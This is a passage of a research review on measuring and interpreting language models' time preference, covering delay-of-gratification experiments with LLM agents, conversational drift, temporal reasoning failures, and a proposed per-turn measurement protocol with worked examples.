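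The 6.2% of agents that claimed at the first step could have been very impatient, or playing someone who was. The 11.4% that claimed later are harder to explain, because they had already chosen to wait when the larger reward was further away. In one run, GPT-4o-mini, playing an adult who was neutral about the treat, waited 17 minutes and then ate the marshmallow with three minutes left. Later claims like this need another cause, such as chance, a misunderstanding of the task or a change in whatever determines the choice.

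### How much could chance explain?

Survival fell from 93.8% after the first step to 82.4% at the end, over 19 further steps. If the hazard was the same at each of them,

h = 1 − (0.824/0.938)^(1/19) = 0.0068

or about 0.7% a step. Such a small error rate is easy to overlook in a test with one question, but over 19 steps it leads 12% of the agents to claim.

Random sampling could produce errors at this rate by changing the wording of the thought that the agent writes before it answers. A thought that happens to begin with how good the marshmallow looks may well lead the agent to claim it. Sampling the answer itself would not produce these errors if the model gave "wait" a probability of 99.3% at that point. The researchers set a parameter called top-p to 0.7, which means that the program draws each token only from the most probable ones that together make up at least 70% of the probability,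 so "eat" would be excluded.

If an agent's preference stayed fixed but its choices were partly random, the hazard would still fall over the run, because waiting becomes more attractive as the remaining delay shrinks. Under the formula for noisy choices that Goli and Singh used, with a noise level μ of 0.25, the chooser with a k of 0.04 has a 40% probability of claiming at the first step, 19% halfway through and 7% with a minute left. So a falling hazard doesn't show that agents become more patient as they wait.

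Pooling different agents has the same effect. In an example from *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, half of an untreated group of patients have a constant hazard of 0.5 and the other half a constant hazard of 0.1. Each patient's risk stays the same, but the group's hazard starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 because the high-risk patients die first, leaving a growing share of low-risk survivors.

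The larger study's main figures fit this explanation well. Suppose 6.2% of agents have a 90% chance of claiming at each step, and the other 93.8% have a 0.65% chance. Then 6.2% claim at the first step, the hazard falls to 1.2% at the second and 0.7% at the third, and 82.3% wait to the end. The first-step and final figures almost exactly match the reported ones, although no agent's chance of claiming changes. The real agents differed at least this much, since they included children who craved sweets and adults who didn't care for them. The hazard model accounts for average differences between conditions and models, but not for every difference between individual runs.

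Even runs of the same model in the same condition can diverge after the first step, because an agent that has already said "I wait" fifteen times may say it again partly for that reason. Its twenty answers are therefore not independent evidence of patience.

A rising hazard is much more informative. Pooling agents with constant hazards can never produce one, and a fixed preference with constant noise predicts a falling one. The second peak for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small is therefore the best evidence in either study that something changed during a run. The models might have changed how much weight they gave to delay, but a longer context could also have made them lose track of the rules. For example, an agent might eat the marshmallow at minute 19 because it thinks it has finished waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues found that reasons based on a misunderstanding appeared mainly in late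 claims.

### When did the typical claim happen?

Bogdanov and colleagues report a median time of about 17 minutes among the agents that claimed, but this cannot be correct given the paper's other figures. If it were, half of those agents would have waited at least 17 of the 20 minutes and then given up just before the reward, which would be strong evidence of a shift.

One of those figures is the restricted mean survival time, the average number of steps an agent waited, which was 16.47. An agent that never claimed counts as having waited for the whole period. If that period were 20 steps, the 82.45% of agents that never claimed would by themselves bring the average to 16.49, so the researchers must have counted 19. If half of the claims had also come after 17 steps or more, the average would have been at least

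0.824 × 19 + 0.088 × 17 = 17.2

which is well above 16.47. Working backwards from 16.47, the agents that claimed had waited only four or five steps on average.

The researchers' analysis of contradictions leads to the same conclusion. They looked for thoughts that argued both for waiting and for eating, and found them in 0.8% of claims in the first six steps, 2.1% in the middle and 2.8% in the last six. Their figures give an overall rate of about 1.25%, which is possible only if at least 60% of the claims came in the first six steps.

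The figure of 17 is probably an average of medians. The paper's breakdown by whether agents could see their peers gives medians of 16.97 and 16.99, labeled as means across cells, where a cell is one model in one condition. In most cells the majority of agents waited, so the median in those cells was the end of the run. If the median was 19 in nine cells out of ten and 0 in the tenth, the average would be 17.1, even though most of the agents that claimed had done so early.

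The same kind of averaging may explain a smaller discrepancy. The researchers collected reasons from 14,025 agents that claimed, which is 16.6% of all runs, but they report that 17.6% claimed. The 17.6% is probably an average of the rates in the 512 cells, which can't all have had the same number of runs. This also makes the hazard of 0.7% a step only approximate.

### The reasons agents gave

The researchers also classified the thought each agent wrote just before it claimed. Two of them read 100 thoughts and agreed on seven categories, and the team then had Gemini 3.0 Flash sort all 14,025. They checked 200 of its labels and found good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

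Craving or impulse was the most common reason for a claim, at 37.4% of classified claims, followed by weighing costs and benefits at 34.4% and fatigue at 10.6%. Impulse fell from 42.6% of claims in the first six steps to 16.0% in the last six, when cost-benefit reasoning accounted for 42.4% and fatigue for 19.7%. Words about desire also became half as frequent over the run, while words about duration, such as "already" and "waited", became more than twice as frequent.

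Pooling the personas could produce much of this pattern, even though it looks like one person's excitement giving way to weariness. Agents playing children cited impulse in 53.8% of their claims and cost-benefit reasoning in 11.6%. For agents playing seniors, the figures were 18.7% and 63.8%. If the agents playing children mostly claimed early, as the hazard patterns suggest, a larger share of the late claims must have come from other personas, so the mix of reasons would change over time even if no individual agent's reasons did.

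The growing share of cost-benefit arguments is also odd, because the case for eating weakens with every minute. A very impatient agent could defend taking one marshmallow with 20 minutes left, but with three minutes left the same calculation strongly favours waiting. So in the late arguments, the agents must have made a mistake, counted costs outside the stated rules, or justified a choice that had some other cause.

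Bogdanov and colleagues don't treat the thoughts as evidence of what caused the claims. They think the models have most likely learned how people write about self-control, and that nothing in them gets tired. They add that the task itself may contribute, because an agent has no long wait to complain about in the first minute.

### Patience or a familiar story?

The marshmallow experiment is so well known that descriptions of it almost certainly appear in the models' training data. A model could reproduce the pattern in those descriptions, where waiting is the admired choice and small children often give in, without weighing the delay. That would be consistent with the results, in which agents without a role nearly always waited and agents playing children were much more likely to eat. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the numbers the same and disguising the task, for instance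 as a choice between one processing credit now and two after 20 steps.

The rewards had little value to the models, which can't eat marshmallows and received the 1 or 2 points only as entries in a log. Waiting required only that they write "I wait" again. The coding agent, however, has to do difficult work to continue with the rebuild while a user waits for the invoices, and a failed test may give it a good reason to change its plan. The Carleton studies were deliberately designed without such complications. That design makes the fixed-preference prediction unusually clear, but the results provide little evidence about whether an agent would finish the rebuild.

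The choice of models also limits the findings. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the two with a late rise in hazard, are small, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. A larger model might show no second peak, or show one only after hundreds of steps. Twenty short steps also produce far less text than a long agent task, so any effect of a very long context was unlikely to appear.

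## What do longer dialogues and agent tasks show about drift and the handling of time?

No published study appears to have estimated a model's discount rate at several points in one conversation or agent task. Such a study would compare the model's indifference points at, for example, the first, tenth and fortieth messages. In the closest existing research, one experiment estimates patience in a task that requires waiting, but without a running conversation. Other studies follow models through conversations and tasks, but they measure opinions, wording, factual answers or the handling of deadlines.

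### Patience in a job search

Like the marshmallow experiment, a job search requires a choice between taking what is available and waiting for something better. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested language models on a job-search problem that the economist John McCall published in 1970. Each day, an unemployed worker gets one job offer at a wage w. They can accept it and earn w every day from then on, or refuse it, collect a benefit b and get a new offer the next day.

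Patience enters through β, the discount factor for a delay of one day. A permanent job is worth w + βw + β²w + …, which adds up to w/(1 − β). The worker should therefore accept if

w/(1 − β) ≥ b + β·E[v(w′)]

Here w′ is tomorrow's offer, v(w′) is the value of making the best choice when it arrives, and E is the average over all possible offers. The lowest wage that satisfies this condition is the reservation wage, and a more patient worker has a higher one.

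Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and every offer is either $100 or $200, with equal probability. Refusing $100 costs the worker $50 today, in return for an even chance of an extra $100 a day from tomorrow. The worker is indifferent when 50 = 0.5 × 100 × β/(1 − β), which gives a β of 0.5. A worker with a lower β takes the $100, and one with a higher β waits for $200.

Cook and colleagues offered models a range of wages, looked for the wage at which each model switched from refusing to accepting, and calculated the β that would explain it. Each prompt contained a single offer and no earlier refusals. The results therefore show what a model would do on one day of a search, but not whether it would accept a lower wage after refusing ten offers.

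The average β was mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8 a day, a dollar received in a week is worth only 21 cents now. It would be worth 98 cents at the k of 0.0025 that Qwen3-4B had on the 27-item questionnaire.

There are good reasons to doubt that such low values reflect time preference alone. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which isn't rational at any value of β. The prompt also stated a daily chance that the worker would die, and a higher chance should make a worker less choosy. In the regressions, it had no significant effect on the reservation wage for seven of the eight models, and it made the eighth, OLMo 2, choosier. A very impatient worker would hardly react to a small risk of death, so the lack of effect could reflect either extreme impatience or a failure to look ahead at all.

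The wording of the problem also affected β. Cook and colleagues also presented the problem as the sale of a financial asset, partly because many models recognised McCall's job-search version. Mistral Small 3.1's β was 0.46 higher in the job version than in the asset version, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower.

The study also compared how well steering works in simple and more complex decisions. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. A steering vector built from a currency-trading version of this game also changed the models' offers in the ordinary version, though Gemma 3's offers changed only at extreme steering strengths.

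In the job search, new vectors for patience and risk tolerance gave inconsistent results. The risk vector moved Phi 4's β over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. Assigned personas also had less effect, explaining about 1% of the variation in Gemma 3's job-search answers, compared with about 65% in its dictator-game offers.

These results suggest that patience in a search is harder to steer than generosity in a single decision. Because the vectors were new, the results can't show whether a vector that works on simple questions would also work in a search. Mráz and Shenk's success in steering choices between two payments is therefore weak evidence that anyone could steer a coding agent's decision to continue a rebuild.

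### Changed opinions and changed actions

A before-and-after test is the simplest way to look for a shift during a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something else to do, and then asked it again. They recorded the models' stated beliefs and their behaviour, which usually meant choosing a software tool that implied a position on the same issue.

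In some runs, the model debated another model or listened to its attempts at persuasion for up to ten rounds. In others, it read long political texts or researched a topic online. The table shows how often answers and actions changed. The persuasion row covers attempts that used factual information.

| Activity | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated belief | Claude 4 Sonnet, behaviour |
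|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The debate and persuasion runs used questions about safety and morality, while the reading and research runs used political ones, so the difference in their results may be partly due to the topics. A model that changes its mind after hearing a good argument hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The study's main results don't show how often the models would have changed their answers if they were simply asked again. But chance is unlikely to explain the reading results, because the models' stated beliefs tended to move towards the politics of the text.

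Geng and colleagues then tested which parts of a text changed a model's answers. Reading conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers in this test, and the figure was the same when the researchers removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. They conclude that broad framing matters more than specific information. But the figure was also 90% when Grok 4 read only those 200 sentences, so in this case either part of the text was enough. If choices about time behave the same way, deleting a user's remarks about money from a conversation might not restore the model's original choices.

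The most useful result for time preference is that, as the researchers extended persuasion from two rounds to ten, stated beliefs changed early and then steadied, while behaviour continued to change. Something similar could happen with the coding agent. At the fortieth message, it might still say that it would rather rebuild the billing software than patch it, yet choose patches more and more often as it works. A test made up only of questions would miss this. However, Geng and colleagues did not study choices about time or test how long any of the changes lasted.

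### Does drift grow or level off?

Researchers use "drift" for a gradual departure from earlier behaviour or from a goal. Each deviation stays in the context and can lead to another, but Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off as a conversation gets longer.

They gave the same conversation to a test model and to GPT-4.1, which served as a reference, and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to possible next tokens. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

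D = Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/p(y)]

Here q(y) is the test model's probability for token y, and p(y) is the reference model's. D is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they differ. The researchers describe its change from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g is a systematic pull, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g(D) = 5 − 0.5D and there is no random variation, a divergence that starts at 2 rises to 6, 8 and 9 over the next three turns and settles at 10, where the pull is zero. If a reminder subtracts 1 at every turn, the divergence settles at 8.

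Dongre and colleagues tested this in two settings, and the divergence did not keep growing in either. In an eight-turn rewriting task, a user made requests that conflicted more and more with the original instructions. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the test model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Repeating the goal to the simulated customers at turns 4 and 7 reduced their average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Another AI model rated how well the customers kept to their goals, and with the reminders their average scores rose from below 2.9 out of 5 to at least 3.3.

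Reminders did not always help. In the rewriting task, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. In some customer-service runs, the divergence began to rise again after a reminder.

The evidence for a stabilising pull is weaker than the evidence that divergence didn't grow. The researchers fitted the line ΔD = a + bD to the changes in divergence (D) between turns and took a negative slope b as a sign of the pull. But b would also be negative if divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next. High values would then usually be followed by lower ones, and b would be about −1. The estimates without reminders were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which, taken literally, means that the swings grow by 44% every turn and never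 settle. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit the line to, and are weak evidence about what would happen by turn 40.

Divergence is also a poor measure of time preference. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives patching and rebuilding a probability of 50% each. A test model that gives patching 80% has a divergence of 0.19, and so does one that gives rebuilding 80%. A model could therefore switch from favoring patching to favoring rebuilding during a conversation without any change in D. D also wouldn't show a shift that both models shared. If forty messages about an emergency made the test model and GPT-4.1 equally impatient, the divergence between them would stay the same.

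Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, report that errors grow over successive turns. Their benchmark, ChronoScope, contains about 1.47 million short series of factual questions. The first question in a series names a year, and later ones often leave it out. For example, a user might ask who was the British prime minister in 2012 and then who was the deputy prime minister at that time. A model that names the current deputy has failed to apply the year from the first question.

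Atri and colleagues call this error "present-day bias" or "present bias". Economists use "present bias" to mean the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, but this error has nothing to do with impatience.

Even when the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with correct answers, accuracy fell from 16.4% at the first follow-up question to 10.4% at the fifth and later ones. The share of present-day answers rose from 6.4% to 9.7%, counting only questions where the present-day answer would be wrong. But accuracy on the last question of a series shows a more complicated pattern:

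| Questions in series | ChatGPT-4, correct earlier answers | ChatGPT-4, its own earlier answers | Qwen 2.5 7B, correct earlier answers | Qwen 2.5 7B, its own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.8% | 35.2% | 48.1% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 32.1% | 52.5% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 54.8% | 28.1% | 55.6% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 53.1% | 12.1% | 57.2% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 49.8% | not reported | 51.5% | not reported |

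Both models did slightly better as the series grew to four or five questions when the context contained correct answers, but much worse when it contained their own answers. This suggests that the models' earlier mistakes, rather than the length of the conversation, cause most of the drop in performance.

The comparison is confounded because series of different lengths contain different kinds of questions. With correct earlier answers, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 67.5% of the time in series about whether a fact stayed true over a period, which are mostly four questions long, but only 2.7% of the time in two-question series where the second question changed the year. None of the figures for each follow-up question is above 16.4%, yet every model's overall accuracy with correct earlier answers was at least 23%, so the follow-up figures presumably come from an unusually hard subset of the questions.

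Whether drift accumulates therefore seems to depend on what researchers measure and what stays in the context. Divergence from another model levelled off over eight turns, as did stated beliefs during persuasion. But behaviour kept changing over ten rounds, and factual errors built up when models had to rely on their own mistakes. If time preference behaves like factual errors, a coding agent that has already chosen several patches may become more likely to choose another. Removing those choices from the context might then restore its original pattern better than a reminder would.

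It is also unclear how far drift can be reversed. Reminders usually reduced the divergence but never came close to eliminating it. Similarly, self-criticism only partly restored Gemma's representation of facts about chakras.

### Losing track of time

A model can change its choice without any change in its discount rate if it loses track of the date. Suppose a conversation establishes that today is 1 March and that a client will pay $80 on 31 March. With a hyperbolic discount rate k of 0.01 per day, the payment is worth $61.54 now, so the model chooses it over an immediate $50. If the model later treats the payment as 90 days away, its value falls to $42.11 and the model takes the $50. Atri and colleagues tested only factual questions, but a model that loses track of which year a user is asking about could plausibly also lose track of today's date.

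Deadlines also require an agent to estimate how much time its own actions take. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used time at a simulated speaking rate of 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule. Half the pairs were told only the total time at the start, while the other half also saw the remaining time at every turn.

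Both agents ran on the version of GPT-5.1 that ChatGPT used at the time. They reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without a countdown and 97 of 300 with one. The offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but the agents accepted 0.6% of them without a countdown and 4.5% with one.

The agents had enough time to reach a deal. Without the countdown, a typical message was 93 words and took 37 seconds, so even the shortest limit left room for about six messages. When the researchers limited the number of messages instead of the time, 99% of pairs reached a deal within five messages. The agents could evidently negotiate under a limit, but did badly when it was set in seconds.

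This failure looks like too much patience. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the agents gave much more weight to a better contract later than to a good one now. The opposite mistake would look like impatience. If the coding agent wrongly believed that three hours had passed since the user asked for the invoices, it might settle for the patch even though it still had time for the rebuild.

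About two-thirds of the pairs with a countdown still missed the deadline, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the failed negotiations. Sehgal and colleagues report that words conveying urgency could work better than a countdown in seconds, and that telling agents to keep track of time themselves helped some models and harmed others. The countdown may therefore have worked partly by drawing attention to the deadline. In research on time preference, adding a clock to a conversation could likewise change a model's choices for reasons unrelated to the delay to a reward.

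Agents also have trouble with time that passes between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether agents call a tool for fresh information or answer from what is already in the context. An agent that checked a share price a minute ago can probably reuse the result, but after three hours it should check again. The researchers compared the agents' decisions with what people said they would prefer in each situation. Even with timestamps in the context, no model scored above 65% on the study's normalised measure of agreement. Changing the prompt helped most models only a little, but further training for this purpose could work better.

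Deciding whether to check information again resembles an intertemporal choice, because answering now saves time, while checking again usually gives a better answer later. An agent looks impatient if it answers from a three-hour-old price and patient if it repeats a check after ten seconds, but in either case it may simply have failed to consider how old the information was.

### Short-sighted plans and forgotten goals

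An agent can also look impatient because it hasn't worked out where its actions lead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied this in a task where an agent answers a question by moving through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They made the result of each move certain and guaranteed that a correct path existed.

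One experiment compared three ways of choosing a move with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first took the move with the highest immediate score. The second, beam search, kept several promising paths open but still ranked them by their scores so far. The third, lookahead, simulated what would follow each move and chose based on the results. As questions required longer paths, accuracy fell quickly with the first two methods and more slowly with lookahead. The first two methods also often began with a trap, a move that scored well immediately but led to a poor outcome.

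This could distort an estimate of patience. Suppose that patching the billing software scores 3 points and leads to nothing more, while starting the rebuild scores 1 point but makes a 10-point step available next. An agent that compares only immediate scores chooses the patch. A researcher who assumed that it had considered both steps would infer that 3 > 1 + 10β, so that β, the weight the agent gives to the next step, is less than 0.2. But the agent never considered the next step, so β can't be estimated from its choice.

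Wang and colleagues prove that choosing moves by their immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. Whichever move scores highest, one can construct a task in which that move earns nothing and a lower-scoring one leads to a reward of any size. Looking just one step ahead avoids the problem in some of these tasks.

These proofs apply to agents that choose by immediate scores, and it is debatable how well that describes a language model's reasoning. A coding agent that writes "if I patch this now, the engineers will spend days on repairs next year" has considered a later consequence, even if only in words. The experiment also used a small model from 2024. The study is therefore better evidence that poor planning can look like impatience than that current agents plan poorly.

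Poor planning could also be mistaken for a persistent preference. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all three methods did equally well, and when they forced a trap, all three failed. Similarly, a coding agent that chooses a patch at step 3 could make the rebuild harder for the rest of the task. Its later patches would follow from that first choice, so counting them all as signs of impatience would exaggerate it.

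The marshmallow experiment largely avoided this problem because the prompt stated both outcomes. A researcher could similarly tell the coding agent what the patch and the rebuild would each lead to. If the agent chooses the patch during the task but the rebuild when told the results, poor planning is a likelier explanation than impatience. But the agent may also choose the rebuild because the description draws attention to the long-term benefit, so the researcher should describe both options in equal detail.

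Finally, an agent can lose track of its goal. According to Dongre and colleagues, Mehri and others (2025) found that even capable models struggle to keep to a simulated customer's goal as a conversation gets longer. Suppose the company told the coding agent at the start to minimise repair work over the next year. By step 70, the context is full of failed tests and messages about unpaid invoices, and the agent may start to treat sending the invoices as its only goal. It would then choose the patch, even if it still gave next year's repairs the same weight whenever it considered them. To check for this, a researcher could repeat the original instruction without adding anything about the costs or benefits of waiting. If the agent then returned to the rebuild, it had probably lost track of the goal rather than become less patient.

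## How could time preference be measured at each turn of a conversation?

Researchers could use existing methods to track a model's discount rate through a conversation. The protocol below takes its structure from research on personas and factuality, and its questions from research on discounting. It is not an established standard, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

### Asking in a copy of the conversation

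A question about money stays in the context and may affect every later answer. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ContextEcho*, a study of long coding sessions. They made a copy of the context, called a branch, at a chosen point, added a question to it, recorded the answer and discarded the branch, so the original session never contained the question.

Only the context carries over from one model call to the next, so a branch of the conversation starts from exactly the same point as the original.

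To measure time preference at turn 20, a researcher would copy the conversation up to that turn and add a question that offers one choice. Mráz and Shenk wrote theirs as a request for advice from a user who can take one sum now or another in a given number of days. They gave most delays in days because "in a year" has associations with the calendar that "in 365 days" lacks. The researcher would then change the later amount and ask again in a fresh copy of the conversation. Since each copy contains only one of these choices, the amounts in earlier questions can't influence the answer.

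If the model always outputs its most probable next word, the researcher can halve the range of amounts after each answer, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did. Starting from a range of $50 to $1,000, ten questions are enough to find the indifference point to the nearest dollar. If the model samples its words at random, a single unlucky answer can make the search keep the wrong half of the range. Asking about a fixed set of amounts several times each and fitting a curve to the answers is then safer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) takes this approach, estimating the probability of choosing the later payment for each combination of delay and percentage gain. Switching Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on or off changed the curves fitted to its answers, so the researcher should use the same setting at every turn.

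Researchers should present each choice in both orders and with two styles of label, such as a/b and x/y. A model that always picks the first option will then choose the later payment in exactly half of the versions at every amount, which looks like indifference. The indifference point should therefore be the amount at which the share of later choices rises from below half to above half. If the share never crosses half in this way, researchers should record that there is no indifference point.

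The researcher also has to decide at which turns to ask. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) cut dialogues of over 100 turns at ten evenly spaced points, including one before the first message, and added test questions at each. Even spacing could miss an early change. Ding and colleagues found that models' answers had often changed by the first point they measured and stayed changed, but the change did not grow steadily afterwards. Very long conversations are also rare. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that their dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats. It would therefore be reasonable to measure at turns 0 (the empty context), 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40.

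With ten amounts, four versions of each question, four delays and six turns, one conversation needs 960 branches. These take less computation than one might expect, because each answer is only a few words long and the provider can often reuse its computation for the shared part of the context.

Refusals need separate treatment because dropping them could make k appear to change across turns. Ding and colleagues found that a model may say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but name Python as its favourite programming language after a long coding session. A model could similarly refuse to choose between two payments at turn 0 and choose readily at turn 20.

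### Measuring the effect of asking

Branches show what the model would choose if nobody had asked before. But a real user may ask for financial advice several times in one conversation, and the earlier answers stay in the context. The protocol therefore needs a second arm (a group of conversations that all receive the same treatment) in which the questions are part of the main conversation.

The researcher could test whether earlier answers affect later ones by running the same series of user messages twice. In the first version, the researcher asks about money only in branches. In the second, the user also asks a question about money at turns 1, 5 and 10, and the model's answers stay in the conversation. At turn 20, the researcher uses branches to measure the indifference point in both versions. Suppose that $50 now was equivalent to $65 in 30 days at the start of both versions, but by turn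 20 it is equivalent to $80 in the first and only $68 in the second. The earlier answers would then have kept the later ones close to the starting point.

A third version could include an unrelated question at the same turns, such as which of two printers to buy. If this version also ended at $68, the result would be due to the interruptions rather than to the questions being about money.

A model will sometimes answer the same question differently even when nothing has happened in between. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Qwen3 switched to the later payment at the fifth question the first time it was asked and at the fourth question the second time, a difference of one cent. Researchers should therefore repeat questions at the same turn to find out how large such differences usually are.

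### What to compare the conversation with

A change between turn 1 and turn 20 could come from the topic, the context length, the model's role or several other causes. Each of the following comparisons isolates one of these causes.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Empty context | The model's choices before the conversation |
| Neutral text of equal length | The effect of length |
| The same content told as a story | The effect of the content when the model has not taken part in the events |
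| An urgent topic or a long-term one | Whether the subject determines the direction of the change |
| The opposite role | Whether choices follow the part the model is playing |
| A replayed conversation or a self-generated one | The effect of the model having written its own replies |
| A fixed date or an advancing one | The effect of stated calendar time |
| A return to neutral talk | Whether the change lasts |

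The empty context matters because a conversation may affect the model from its first message. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) measures changes from the first checkpoint within each conversation, and acknowledges that if the model's behaviour is already wrong at that point, the wrong behaviour becomes the standard. *SPASM* (2026) compares simulated people's answers at set turns of a long dialogue with their answers from before it, measuring how far apart the answers are in meaning. For choices between payments, counting the choices is better, since two differently worded answers can recommend the same payment.

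A study of time preference should use both meaningless filler and an ordinary conversation, for example about formatting a spreadsheet, as neutral text. Ding and colleagues used filler similar to "lorem ipsum", with the same number of characters and the same turn structure as the real session. But a real session with its contents shuffled, or one from an unrelated project, changed the models' answers about as much as the original did. If they had compared the original only with filler, they could have attributed the effect to the history of that particular session. Similarly, if a spreadsheet conversation raises k as much as an urgent one does, urgency is not the cause.

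The urgent and long-term conversations should be equally long and contain no facts that bear on the test question. One might be about a software outage and the other about planting a forest. The tests should cover more than one subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several subject areas. The models' activations stayed close to their usual assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, and moved furthest from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. A coding conversation that leaves k unchanged is therefore weak evidence about how the model would respond to someone in distress.

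To test the effect of a role, the researcher could have the model argue for patching the billing software immediately in one conversation and for rebuilding it in another, with the same facts in both. The researcher could then switch the roles halfway through. If k rises and falls with the position the model is defending, role-play is a likely explanation, as it was when two copies of a model argued about consciousness.

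In replayed conversations, every model reads the same words, so a difference between two models can't come from different conversations. Conversations that a model generates itself are closer to real use. Lampinen and colleagues found similar shifts with both in their study of factuality, but nobody has checked whether this holds for time preference.

To test the effect of the date, one version of the conversation could give the date as 1 March throughout, while the other moves it to 1 May by turn 20. The test question gives delays in days from the stated date, so a model with time-invariant preferences should have the same discount rate k in both versions.

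Finally, the researcher could continue the urgent conversation beyond turn 20 in two ways, with ten turns about the spreadsheet or ten more about the outage. The second version is necessary because an effect may fade even if the subject stays the same. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models gradually lost their assigned personas and answered more like models without one, especially in conversations about practical tasks. Even if the model clearly recovered after the spreadsheet turns, the cause would be ambiguous. Ding and colleagues restored most models' usual style with one short exchange that reminded them how to behave, but their placebo tests suggest that the interruption itself caused part of the recovery.

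### A worked example

Suppose that a user and a model spend twenty turns on an outage in the company's billing software. At turn 1, the model treats $50 now as equivalent to $65 in 30 days. At turn 20, it requires $80. Under the hyperbolic formula, the first amount corresponds to a k of 0.010 a day, as before, and the second to

k = (80/50 − 1)/30 = 0.020 a day

So k has doubled. At turn 1 the model would advise someone choosing between $50 now and $70 in 30 days to wait, but at turn 20 it would advise them to take the $50.

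This could still be good advice if the outage has left the user short of cash. The researcher should also ask on behalf of someone unconnected with the conversation, such as a friend of the user who has savings and no debts, and describe that person identically at both turns. The table shows how this and other checks at turn 20 would help explain the change. Unless otherwise noted, each amount is the payment in 30 days that is equivalent to $50 now.

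| Check at turn 20 | Result that supports a shift in time preference | Result that suggests another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question in new branches | Close to $80 each time | Widely scattered amounts: chance |
| Use twenty turns about a spreadsheet instead | $65 | $80: length, or conversation in general |
| Use twenty turns about planting a forest | $65 or less | $80: any absorbing topic |
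| Ask about the friend's money | $80 | $65: the user's circumstances |
| State that a bank guarantees both payments | $80 | $65: doubts about payment |
| Change the delay to 7 or 180 days | $57 or $230 | A different pattern: risk or a deadline |
| Tell the model to drop any role | $80 | $65: role-play |
| Ask about the timing of repairs to other software | Less patient than at turn 1 | No change: something specific to money |

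If the amount for the friend returned to $65, there would be little reason to think the model had become less patient in general. The last check is less decisive, because a model could discount money and repairs at different rates and change only one of those rates.

The story version is more useful for explaining a shift than for showing that one occurred. If the model also required $80 after reading a story about an outage, the content alone would be enough to cause the change. If it required $65, its own part in the conversation would probably matter.

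If all the checks gave the results in the middle column, the researcher could say that the conversation about the outage had made the model less patient, in the sense that its choices had changed without a relevant change in the facts. The researcher would need many such conversations to estimate how often this happens.

### The regression and the number of conversations

A regression can combine the results from different turns and conditions:

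log k = α + β·turn + γ·condition + δ·(turn × condition) + u + ε

Suppose the condition is 1 for urgent conversations and 0 for neutral ones. Then β is the change in log k per turn in neutral conversations, γ is the initial difference in log k between the two kinds, and δ is how much more log k changes per turn in urgent ones. The term u lets each conversation start with a different k, and ε is random variation.

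In the worked example, log k rises by log(0.020/0.010), or 0.69, over 19 turns. That is 0.036 per turn, or about a 3.7% increase in impatience each time. If k stays constant in neutral conversations, δ is also 0.036. The logarithm gives equal weight to a change from 0.010 to 0.020 and one from 0.10 to 0.20, and keeps a few very high values from dominating the result.

A straight line may not describe how time preference changes over a conversation. Dongre and colleagues found that divergence levelled off, and Ding and colleagues found that changes appeared early. Suppose that k doubles from 0.010 to 0.020 by turn 5 and then stays there. A line fitted to measurements at turns 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 would show a gradual rise from about 0.015 to 0.022, misstating both the timing and the size of the change. The researcher can avoid this by estimating a separate coefficient for each measured turn.

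Missing indifference points are also a problem. If the model rejects even $1,000 in 30 days, its k is above 0.63, but the exact value is unknown. Leaving out these cases would overstate the model's patience, because they are the ones where it is least patient. A censored regression is better, because it can use the information that k is above some limit. At the other extreme, a model that would wait for $50 or less has a k of zero or below, which has no logarithm. If this happens often, the researcher should instead model the probability of choosing the later payment at each amount.

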